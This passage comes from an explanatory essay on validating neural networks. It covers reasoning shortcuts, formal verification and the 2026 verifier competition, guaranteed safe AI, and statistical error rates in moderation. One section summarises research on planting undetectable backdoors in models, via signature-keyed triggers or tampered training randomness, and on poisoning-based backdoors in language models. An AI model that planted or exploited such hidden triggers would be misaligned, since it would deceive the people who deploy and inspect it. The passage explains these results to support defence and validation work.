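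Those concepts may not mean what their names suggest. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a model follows a correct rule and gives correct answers but attaches the wrong meanings to the concepts in the rule. In the paper's main example, developers give a car the rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and they label the training pictures only "stop" or "go". If the network's "red light" output responds to pedestrians and its "pedestrian" output responds to red lights, the car still stops every time it should.

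The mistake becomes apparent when the rule changes. If the developers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road.

Under the original rule, the car must stop in three situations: a pedestrian, a red light, or both. The network must recognize an empty road, or the car would stop for nothing. But it can label each of the other three situations as any of the three, and the car will still stop when it should. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible labelings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

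More data of the same kind doesn't remove any of them. Marconato and colleagues show mathematically that if several combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, at least one wrong reading of the concepts fits the data as well as the correct one. This holds even with unlimited examples whose answers are all labelled correctly. The result assumes that the network is flexible enough to learn any of the readings and that nobody labels the concepts themselves.

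After training, the developers could work out what each output means by comparing the outputs with a set of annotated pictures. If the network has only swapped pedestrians and red lights, they can swap the names back. Five of the 26 shortcuts are reshufflings like this. The other 21 merge at least two situations into one report, and renaming can't separate them because the reports no longer contain the difference. Earlier layers of the network might still contain it, as the probes of the Qwen models suggest, but a rule that works only on the reported concepts can't use it.

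The most direct remedy is to label the concepts during training. This costs more, and in the worst case it requires annotating every possible combination of concepts. Marconato and colleagues compare ten strategies, and none of those tested on a real driving dataset removed every shortcut. Engineers can at least estimate the number of possible shortcuts before training, using a tool that can do this for larger problems. If the count is zero, correct answers guarantee correct concepts, provided the assumptions hold.

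### Patterns of neurons as a specification

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) tried to extract a specification from the trained network itself. In the networks they used, each neuron is either on or off for a given input. Pictures of the same class tend to share many of these on/off states, so Geng and colleagues used the shared states, which they call a *neural activation pattern*, as a description of the class.

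The pattern for the handwritten digit 0 comes from running all the training pictures of 0 through the network. One list holds the neurons that came on in at least a chosen share of the pictures, and a second holds those that stayed off in at least that share. A new picture follows the pattern if it switches on every neuron in the first list and none in the second. With the share set at 100%, 967 of the 980 test pictures of 0 followed the pattern, but so did 20 pictures of other digits. Lowering the share to 99% made the lists longer and the pattern stricter, so only 775 pictures of 0 followed it, along with one picture of another digit. At 90%, no pictures of other digits followed the pattern, but only 111 pictures of 0 did.

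The researchers then used proof software to show that the network can never assign certain wrong labels to inputs that follow a given pattern. The patterns they could verify covered up to 84% of the test pictures. The earlier method, which proves properties of inputs close to individual training pictures, covered none.

This is a real advance for proof, but the proof only connects a pattern in the network to the label the network gives. It doesn't establish whether that label matches what the picture shows, which the validator of a weapon would want to know. Geng and colleagues include a test picture whose official label is 7 but which follows their verified pattern for 1. They use it to argue that data can be imperfect too. The digit may well be ambiguous, but a person has to judge that, and the proof is equally valid whether 7 or 1 is correct.

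In the truck example, a network that relies on the background would also have a pattern. Pictures with a field in the background would follow it, and the software might prove that the network labels every input that follows the pattern "military". For validation to succeed, the pattern would have to pick out military trucks, and people could establish that only by looking at pictures that follow it.

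### Faults that someone has hidden

In the examples so far, the unwanted behaviour was accidental. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a trainer who adds it on purpose. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company builds in a *backdoor*, a mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key make a tiny change to an application, such as altering the last digits of the amount, to get the decision they want. The model is as accurate as promised on ordinary applications.

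They prove two main results. One applies to any model and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can easily check. The altered model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. People who can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. This result does not cover someone who studies the model's internal workings.

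In the other result, the company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. Even if the bank inspects every weight and all the training data, no efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the model, can distinguish the model from one trained honestly. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, of the kind used in cryptography, are hard to solve. It covers only two simple types of model, one known as random Fourier features and the other a network with random features in a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the result extends to other popular training methods, and the networks in drones and chatbots are much deeper than the ones it covers.

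The results assume a dishonest trainer, so they don't imply that an honestly trained network contains hidden triggers. But they do mean that careful inspection can't be guaranteed to reveal everything in a network. Some defences don't depend on detecting a trigger. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the company used them, although this makes training more expensive and is hard to arrange when the company also contributes its own expertise. The bank could also add random noise to each application to drown out the secret change, but it would need to know roughly how large the change is.

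An attacker who can only tamper with the labels is weaker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that the condition that triggers a backdoor planted this way can't be secret in the way a cryptographic key is. If a training process can learn the condition from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with as many examples of the same kind can run the same process and learn it just as well. Kaneko's experiments on four language models were consistent with this result.

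The proof assumes the defender has inputs correctly labelled as triggering the backdoor or not. In practice, defenders may have no such inputs and may not even suspect a backdoor. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing the condition that triggers the backdoor and leaves open how to detect that a backdoor exists. It also does not defeat Goldwasser's construction, which works through the random numbers instead of the labels.

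### Faults that inspection has found

Most faults are not hidden by cryptographers, and researchers who look for them find some. Dan describes work by Zou and Marttinen (2026), who could read the correct depth order of objects from a model's activations even when the model gave the wrong answer. Writing the correct order back into the activations corrected some of the answers. Dan repeated this with the block scenes. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because changing the activations changed the answers. It shows that the model can use the information, and roughly where the information gets lost.

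Christian and colleagues came closer to reading a learned concept in full, at least on a very small scale. They had ten openly available reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A *token* is a unit of text that a language model handles as a single piece, often a word or part of one. Some of the models had about 128,000 possible answers and others had about 256,000. The method tests the models' outputs and doesn't look inside them, but it is exhaustive, so it gives a complete ranking of one-token answers to this one question by each model's scores.

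The top of one model's list sensibly includes "love", "wonder" and "hope". The words near the bottom include slurs, names of violent crimes, "blacks" and, oddly, "pathologist". Across the models, Christian and colleagues found consistently low scores for words that refer to groups such as Black people, Jews and homosexuals. They suggest that training for harmlessness may be responsible. This would make sense if labellers had rejected many hateful answers that mentioned these groups, because the models could then have learned to penalise any mention of the groups as well as the hatred. The learned concept would then be wrong even though the labels were right. The models also overvalued common words, and their rankings differed considerably, even among models from the same developer.

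A developer could act on findings like these, much as the Tornado inquiry could recommend tighter criteria, because they are specific, anyone with the models can check them, and they suggest what to change in the training data. But the method can't cover the whole concept, because the number of possible answers grows too quickly with length. With 256,000 tokens, there are about 65 billion possible two-token answers, and a chatbot's answers often run to hundreds of tokens. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a program that searches for sequences with extreme scores. This search can find more faults, but if it finds none, there may still be some among the answers it didn't try.

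## What formal proof can establish about a trained network

Testers can work out how a mine behaves at every weight from two test loads because they know how springs work. They have no comparable knowledge of a trained network, so correct answers on two pictures don't prove that it will answer correctly on a third. *Formal verification* can fill part of this gap by proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, including untested ones. Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a formula.

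Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the usual problem as:

for every *x*, if *P*(*x*) then *Q*(*f*(*x*))

Here *f* is the network, *P* is a condition on its input and *Q* is a condition on its output. A program called a *verifier* tries to prove the statement or find a *counterexample*, an input that meets *P* but whose output violates *Q*.

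People have to supply both conditions. For the drone, they might want *P* to be "the picture shows a civilian car" and *Q* to be "the network does not label it a tank". Nobody knows how to write *P*, but *Q* is easy because it only compares the network's scores for the different labels.

### Proving a property of a small network

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how the proofs work:

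*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

ReLU, a function used in many networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose *P* requires *x*₁ to lie between 0.7 and 0.9 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, and *Q* requires the output to be positive.

Infinitely many inputs meet *P*, so the verifier calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The smallest possible value of *x*₁ − *x*₂ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the largest is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Both are positive, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0.4 and 0.8. The value of *x*₂ − *x*₁ is always negative, so the second ReLU outputs zero. The network's output therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.8 for every allowed input, which proves the property. Researchers call this method *interval bound propagation*.

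If *x*₂ can go as high as 0.8, the first ReLU can output anything from 0 to 0.8 and the second anything from 0 to 0.1, so the calculated range for the network's output is −0.1 to 0.8. This includes negative numbers, so the proof fails. The calculated range can be wider than the true one, so a failed proof doesn't show that the property is false. But here the input (0.7, 0.8) gives 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, a counterexample that anyone can confirm by running the network once.

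A calculated range can be wider than the true range of outputs. With a plus instead of a minus between the two ReLUs and the same wider inputs, adding the largest value of each ReLU gives an upper bound of 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. That is too high to prove that the output always stays below 0.85. But the two ReLUs can never be positive at the same time. *Branch and bound* takes account of this by splitting the problem into cases. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second ReLU outputs zero and the total is at most 0.8. If *x*₁ is smaller, the first ReLU outputs zero and the total is at most 0.1. Both are below 0.85, so the property holds.

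When a case is still inconclusive, the verifier splits it again, either on another neuron or by dividing an input range. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best verifiers still combine bounds with splitting. These verifiers use tighter bounds than simple intervals and run the calculations on graphics processors.

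### Why proofs can take so long

Fixing which ReLUs output zero reduces the rest of the network to addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, and standard methods solve that case quickly. But a network with *n* ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ such cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good bounds rule out most of them in bulk, though no known method does this quickly for every network.

There is good reason to doubt that one exists. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) explains how to turn 3SAT, a famously hard kind of puzzle, into a network. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or C" and "not A or B or not C", and the task is to make each letter true or false so that every condition holds.

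The network represents true as 1 and false as 0. For "A or B or C", it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*), which is 0 if all three letters are 0 and 1 otherwise. For "not A", it uses 1 − *a* in place of *a*. The total of these results is the number of conditions that hold. To exclude answers such as "half true", the network has an extra output for each letter, ReLU(*a* − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − *a*) − 0.5, which is zero only when *a* is 0 or 1. A puzzle with *k* conditions has a solution exactly when some input makes the total equal *k* and all the extra outputs zero.

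A method that quickly found counterexamples in every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle. Both problems are *NP-complete*, meaning they are among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. The opposite answer, that no counterexample exists, lacks this easy check because running the network on a single input can't confirm it.

These results concern the worst case. Developers don't build their networks out of logic puzzles, and verifiers settle many practical problems within seconds.

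### A property that engineers could write

The ACAS Xu system advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. The version researchers use to test verifiers consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network has five inputs that describe the other aircraft's position and both aircraft's movement: a distance, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: a weak left turn, a strong left turn, a weak right turn, a strong right turn and "clear of conflict". The system uses the advice with the lowest score.

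The engineers who designed the software could state what it should do. As Cordeiro and colleagues describe it, Property 3 requires that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the test and defined the condition as five ranges. The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and heading almost exactly the opposite way. The aircraft receiving the advice is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the other at 960 or more.

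Readers can check this condition the same way they can check the Patriot's criteria. At those speeds, the two aircraft close at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in under a second. The property covers only a small part of the dangerous encounters, and a proof of it does not cover an aircraft 3,000 feet away. An engineer who notices this can write another property with a longer distance.

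The first attempts to verify ACAS Xu took from seconds to days per problem, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. Each counterexample is a set of distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can picture the encounter and decide whether the advice is dangerous or the property is too strict.

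An image classifier takes pixels as input, and no range of brightness for a given pixel means "pedestrian", because a pedestrian can make any pixel light or dark. Bollig notes that it is extremely hard to specify when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a network.

Faster verifiers would not remove this obstacle. Current verifiers can handle some large image classifiers. In 2026 a verifier called α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties it was given for a network with 138 million weights and 150,528 input values. Each property concerned small changes to the pixels of one chosen photograph, not what a photograph must contain to count as a particular kind of object.

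### What people prove instead

The most common substitute for a written specification is a set of labelled examples. For a picture *x̂* that people have labelled correctly and a small number ε, the network is *locally robust* around *x̂* if it gives the same label as *x̂* to every picture whose pixel values each differ from those of *x̂* by at most ε. If *x̂* shows a truck, people can be confident that every picture in this small region does too, without defining "truck", because an imperceptible change can't turn a truck into something else.

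This is useful protection against an attacker who alters a picture too slightly for anyone to notice, but it covers very little as a specification of "truck". Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a correct specification should apply to every input the network will receive in use. That set usually has no precise definition, so researchers approximate it with small regions around the training examples. In the competition's tests on small colour photographs, ε typically ranges from 1 to 8 brightness steps out of 255. Moving a truck a few pixels to the left changes many pixels by far more than that, so the shifted picture falls outside the region.

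A network can also be provably robust and still have learned the wrong concept. The truck classifier that looked only at the background may well be robust, because changing each pixel by a step or two does not turn a field into a street. Its developers could prove robustness around all 1,000 training pictures without discovering that it ignores the trucks.

Even this limited guarantee comes with a loss of accuracy. For one of the 2026 tests, Kaulen trained classifiers in a way that makes robustness easier to prove. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, one classifier labelled 83.5% of the test pictures correctly. For changes of up to 2 brightness steps, α,β-CROWN could prove that it was both correct and robust on 66.0%. A classifier trained for changes of up to 8 steps labelled 57.2% correctly and was provably robust on 35.5%. Networks trained without regard to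 proof label more than 99% of CIFAR-10 correctly.

Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base the permitted changes on human perception. They require that if a change to a picture doesn't affect a person's decision, it should not affect the machine's. They showed about 2,000 people pictures altered in eight ways, such as by blurring or changing the brightness, and used the answers to determine how much change the machine must tolerate. This justifies the size of the region better than an arbitrary ε does. But the requirement still covers only altered versions of existing pictures, so a verifier could not use it to determine whether a new picture contains a pedestrian.

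Another approach is to learn *P* as well. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) add a small network, called an *input property characteriser*, that recognises a property of the scene from the main network's activations. If it learns to recognise roads that bend sharply to the right, for example, a verifier can try to prove that the car never steers far to the left when the characteriser detects such a bend. The proof then depends on a second learned concept, with its own proxy gap. It doesn't cover bends that the characteriser misses, and developers can only estimate how often that happens by testing the characteriser on labelled pictures. The neuron patterns that Geng and colleagues extracted from a network have the same weakness.

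Researchers can also place a simulator or an image generator in front of the network, so that *P* describes the simulated scene instead of the pixels. In one of the competition's tests, a generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the view from the car behind. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats both networks as one formula and checks whether the estimate stays close to the input distance. In 2026 the best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12.

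"A vehicle 20 metres ahead" is a better condition than a range of pixel values because people can understand it. But the generator learned from examples what such a vehicle looks like. If it never draws one in fog, the proof does not cover fog. Another test avoids learned generators by calculating images from detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms. It checks whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the test's 100 problems, but the camera movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the proofs apply only to the scanned rooms.

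### From the proof to the working system

A verifier proves properties of lists of numbers, but people want guarantees about what those numbers represent, such as cars, sentences and pedestrians. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the *embedding gap*. To prove that a car brakes for pedestrians, engineers would first have to prove a property of the network, which is the only step a verifier does. They would then have to show that this property gives the right response to real scenes once a camera has turned them into numbers, and that the rest of the car's software turns that response into braking.

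Even in simple cases, a verifier can find a counterexample that doesn't correspond to any real input. Suppose a network has an input for a yes-or-no question, with 0 for yes and 1 for no. A verifier could check the two values separately, but each additional question would double the number of cases. Researchers therefore usually let the input take any value between 0 and 1. A proof for the whole range also covers the two real answers, but a counterexample at 0.97 is less useful because no answer corresponds to that value.

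There is also an *implementation gap* between the network the verifier analyses and the one that runs on the device. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the order of operations can change the answer. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding loses the 1. Subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors may change the order of additions from one run to the next.

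These errors are usually tiny, but they can matter for an input close to the boundary between two labels. Cordeiro and colleagues cite two examples. Jia and Rinard found inputs on which a real program broke a property that a verifier had proved for the idealised network, and Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. Other differences come from outside the network. Cidon and colleagues measured a 6% difference in accuracy when they compared whole image-recognition systems, including camera noise and image processing.

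Engineers can narrow this gap by using whole-number arithmetic, which avoids some of the rounding problems, or by having the verifier allow for rounding. Both remedies work because the arithmetic has a precise specification, but nobody has a similar specification for the step from a street to a picture of it.

### The 2026 competition

The verification competition, held every year since 2020, is the best public record of what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools and 25 *benchmarks*, or sets of related problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million, and from one input to 1.2 million.

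The main track contained 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, including every problem in 13 of the benchmarks. Its lowest scores were 61.5% on small vision transformers, which use the same basic design as chatbots, and 63.3% on Kaulen's specially trained classifiers.

The table groups the main-track benchmarks by the kind of property they ask about, and gives α,β-CROWN's results for each group.

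| What the property concerns | Benchmarks | Problems | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or engineering quantities | 6 | 603 | 99.8% | 514 | 88 |
| Scenes or changes produced by a generator or simulator | 4 | 253 | 99.2% | 224 | 27 |
| Small pixel changes to a given picture | 8 | 975 | 79.0% | 525 | 245 |
| Rewordings of a sentence | 1 | 1,080 | 100% | 418 | 662 |
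| Malware | 1 | 150 | 100% | 121 | 29 |
| Tests of the verifiers themselves | 4 | 312 | 99.7% | 180 | 131 |

Only the six benchmarks in the first row have inputs that people can interpret directly. They cover ACAS Xu, wear in aircraft parts, electricity grids, the stability of a quadcopter, other control tasks, and computer systems such as databases. In all six, engineers already had measurable quantities and knew what the network should do with them. The electricity benchmark, for example, tests whether a network's proposed settings would keep power lines and generators within their limits. The four generator and simulator benchmarks also concern conditions that people understand, but only to the extent that the generated scenes are realistic.

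The people who proposed the benchmarks chose the problems, and several removed the easy ones, so the percentages don't measure how safe typical networks are or how hard each kind of property is in general. Some results are still worrying. For traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of 45 robustness properties, and no tool proved any of the 45.

Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. On a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, the organisers marked eight of NeuralSAT's answers and one of α,β-CROWN's as incorrect. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, of which α,β-CROWN solved only 123. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal faulty verifiers. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks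 as incorrect.

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a proof is harder. Some verifiers can write out their proofs so that a smaller, simpler program can check every step. Ladner and colleagues want to require this in the long term.

The 2026 competition also introduced a new version of its specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0. Unlike the old version, it has a precisely defined grammar and can express properties that involve several networks. It also allows more complicated formulas. All 24 main-track benchmarks were available in VNN-LIB 2.0. The new version lets people state relations between numbers more exactly, but they still have to find numbers that correspond to what they mean.

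### Sentences and malware

The closest case to content moderation is the safeNLP benchmark, which uses two small networks that classify sentences. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, a question that chatbots may be legally required to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical questions that a chatbot could answer harmfully.

For each sentence that the network should recognise, the benchmark's designers produced variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Another language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The designers then drew the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the variants of one sentence. The verifier has to prove that the network gives the right answer at every point in the box.

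This goes further than pixel robustness, because the box contains rewordings that a person might use. A platform could use the same method to check that its classifier catches many versions of a known hateful post. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved the property for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662, even though the designers had trained the networks to resist errors inside such boxes.

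The embedding gap affects both results. Most points in a box are not the numbers for any sentence, so a counterexample may not correspond to anything a user could type. The 662 counterexamples therefore don't show that users could fool the network in 61% of cases. A proof covers only rewordings whose numbers fall inside the box, and an insult in slang the designers didn't anticipate may fall outside it. A sentence with nearly the same words but a different meaning, such as a victim quoting the insult, may fall outside the box too. If it falls inside, the proof guarantees that the network gives it the same label as the insult, even though that label is wrong.

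The malware classifiers are larger, with between 102,000 and 1.5 million weights and about 4,000 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 150 problems. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of this benchmark when they published their results, so we can't tell from their report what the 121 proofs guarantee. To prove that a classifier catches all malware, someone would first have to define malware in terms of a file's contents. That is difficult because whether a program is malware can depend on its purpose. The same code might help an administrator manage a computer remotely or help a thief take it over.

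### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending formal guarantees to much more capable AI systems using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below one in a million.

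The proposal moves the specification from the network's inputs to the effects of its actions. This avoids some of the difficulty with pixels, because people often find it easier to say what must not happen than to define every situation in which it might. For example, an electricity grid must not overload its lines, whatever the cameras and sensors show. The verifier also need not analyse the whole AI system, because it could instead check a plan or a simple control program that the system writes.

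Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model or the specification in the cases where they matter most. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that models of the physical world are too incomplete to support strong guarantees. A proof is only as reliable as the model it uses, and a model of how a chatbot's answer affects a reader would also have to describe the reader.

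Harm is hard to specify even with a good model. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a formal definition in which, roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for them than some default. Halpern also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal. The definition makes the concept more precise, but to apply it, people must decide which outcomes to include, how bad each one is, and what the default should be. Platforms now ask human labellers to make these judgements about hateful posts and medical advice.

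Proponents reply that a useful guarantee doesn't need a complete theory of the world or a definition of all harm. A model can include every possibility that hasn't been ruled out, so that a proof still holds when the details are wrong. A specification can cover one task and a few serious dangers. Dalrymple and colleagues describe several levels of rigour for each component, and expect AI to help write the models and specifications for people to review.

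This reply is strong for power grids and aircraft, where engineers already use such models, but weaker for concepts like "good answer". A model cautious enough to treat almost any effect on a reader as possible would rule out almost every answer. If people instead have an AI learn the specification from their judgements, the verifier will prove that the system satisfies another learned concept. People can review what the AI writes only to the extent that they can read it and work out which cases it covers.

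The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funding body, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach. By 2026, the competition results suggested that verifiers in the wider field were improving and that AI was making them easier to build. Wehbe and Bak created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, and the organisers marked none of its main-track answers as incorrect. There is less sign of progress on specifications for concepts that networks learn from examples. None of the 23 main-track benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe defines an object in a photograph, a harmful answer or a hateful post.

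Engineers could specify that the camera-guided drone must stay inside a mapped area, and might be able to prove that its flight software satisfies the specification. They could not do the same for "attack only enemy vehicles" without a definition of an enemy vehicle, and they trained a network because they lacked one.

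## What an error rate measured on samples supports

Nobody can specify exactly what an enemy vehicle looks like, but people can usually recognise one in a picture. Testers can therefore show a trained network pictures that people have labelled and count how often its answer differs from the label. It is harder to work out what that count implies about pictures outside the test.

Testing the mine with two loads established how it would respond to every other weight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that engineers can't reason this way about software because a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, and failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events. Trained networks have the same problem, so testers treat their test pictures as a sample and estimate a failure rate from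 it.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a network fails on a share *p* of the inputs it will meet, and testers draw *n* of those inputs independently and at random. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the chance of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the testers see no failures, they can rule out any *p* that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest *p* they can't rule out satisfies:

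(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the *rule of three*. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Testing 300 pictures without a failure supports a claim that the rate is under 1%. Supporting a claim of under 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 pictures without a failure. If there is one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the 1 in 100,000 claim takes about 474,000 pictures.

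For very small samples, testers must use exact probabilities. In the Ukrainian drone trial, two hits in three attempts counted as a pass. A drone with a true hit rate of 14% would pass about once in 20 trials, so a single pass shows with 95% confidence only that the true hit rate is above roughly 14%. Six of the seven manufacturers passed, which would be very unlikely if all the drones had hit rates that low, but each manufacturer's result is only weak evidence of its own drone's hit rate.

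Littlewood and Strigini argue similarly that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for some period without failing, should give it even odds of running that long again without failing. For an image classifier, 300,000 correct answers would give roughly even odds of an error in the next 300,000 images. A platform that receives 10 million images a day receives that many in about 43 minutes.

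For the most critical software, testing would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait an average of over a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate such reliability this way.

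A development method's past successes are weaker evidence about its next product than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 92% after ten successes. The calculation assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones. This is doubtful for neural networks, because D'Amour and colleagues found that retraining a model with a different random seed can change how it behaves.

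Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years shrink to 16 days. Networks process pictures very quickly, but testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct, and for a picture of a truck, a person has to look at it. At ten seconds a picture, 300,000 pictures take one person about five months of full-time work. Supporting a claim of an error rate under 1 in 10 million would take the same person about 40 years.

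### When the target is rare

Suppose a platform checks 10 million images, of which 100 show child sexual abuse. Its classifier catches 90% of those, a share called its *recall*, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 90 images of abuse and about 10,000 others. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are right, is about 0.9%. Reviewers would have to look at about 112 flagged images for every real case.

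The classifier also labels 99.9% of all images correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would label 99.999% correctly.

For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 9 in every million innocent images. To support that claim, testers would need to run it on roughly 330,000 innocent images without a false alarm, which is feasible. Recall is harder to measure. A random sample of 300,000 images would contain only about three images of abuse, and showing that the classifier misses under 1% of abuse images would take 300 of them, or some 30 million images drawn at random. Testers can use collections of confirmed abuse images instead, but these contain only images already found, and undiscovered ones may be harder to detect.

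Accuracy figures from real platforms can mislead in the same way. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports that eight large platforms published for the second half of 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy, 86% precision and 0.15% recall for its automated moderation of user content. If the three figures describe the same set of items, about 1.1% of the items broke the rules, and a program that flagged nothing would have been almost equally accurate. The low recall may come from an odd definition or a reporting mistake, since YouTube reported 99.96% recall for advertisements. Facebook reported 100% accuracy but 52% recall.

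### Known images and new ones

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives error figures from companies that looked for child abuse in private messages under a temporary EU law. That law lapsed on 3 April 2026 with no replacement, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026). Google's figures cover hash matching, which finds copies of images already on a list. The figures from Yubo, a social network for young people, cover the detection of new images and of grooming.

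| Company | What the figure measures | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) |
| Yubo | Flags on which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |
| Meta | Reversed decisions, as a share of all items acted on | 0.32% | 0.12% |

Yubo's flags were wrong about 18 times as often as Google's in 2023 and about 24 times as often in 2024. Learned detection is probably less precise, because it has to classify material that nobody has seen before, but we can't tell from these figures how much less. The two companies have different users, and Yubo's figures include conversations as well as images. A company can also choose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer children in danger. Google's improvement is based on so few images that it could be due to chance.

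Meta's low figures count only mistakes found through appeals. In 2024 users appealed about 76,900 of 1.5 million decisions, and Meta reversed about 1,800, or 2.3% of those appealed. Nobody knows how many of the other 1.4 million were wrong.

All these percentages are shares of flags or decisions, so they can't be compared with the 0.1% in the worked example, which is a share of innocent images. The Commission's report confuses the two kinds of share. It cites Thorn, an American non-profit that makes detection software, for a classifier that can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". With 90% recall, both figures can be true only if about one image in ten shows abuse. On Microsoft's services, the share of items identified as abuse was 0.00027%, or fewer than three in a million. If that is close to the true share, a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate and 90% recall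 would have a precision of about 0.25%.

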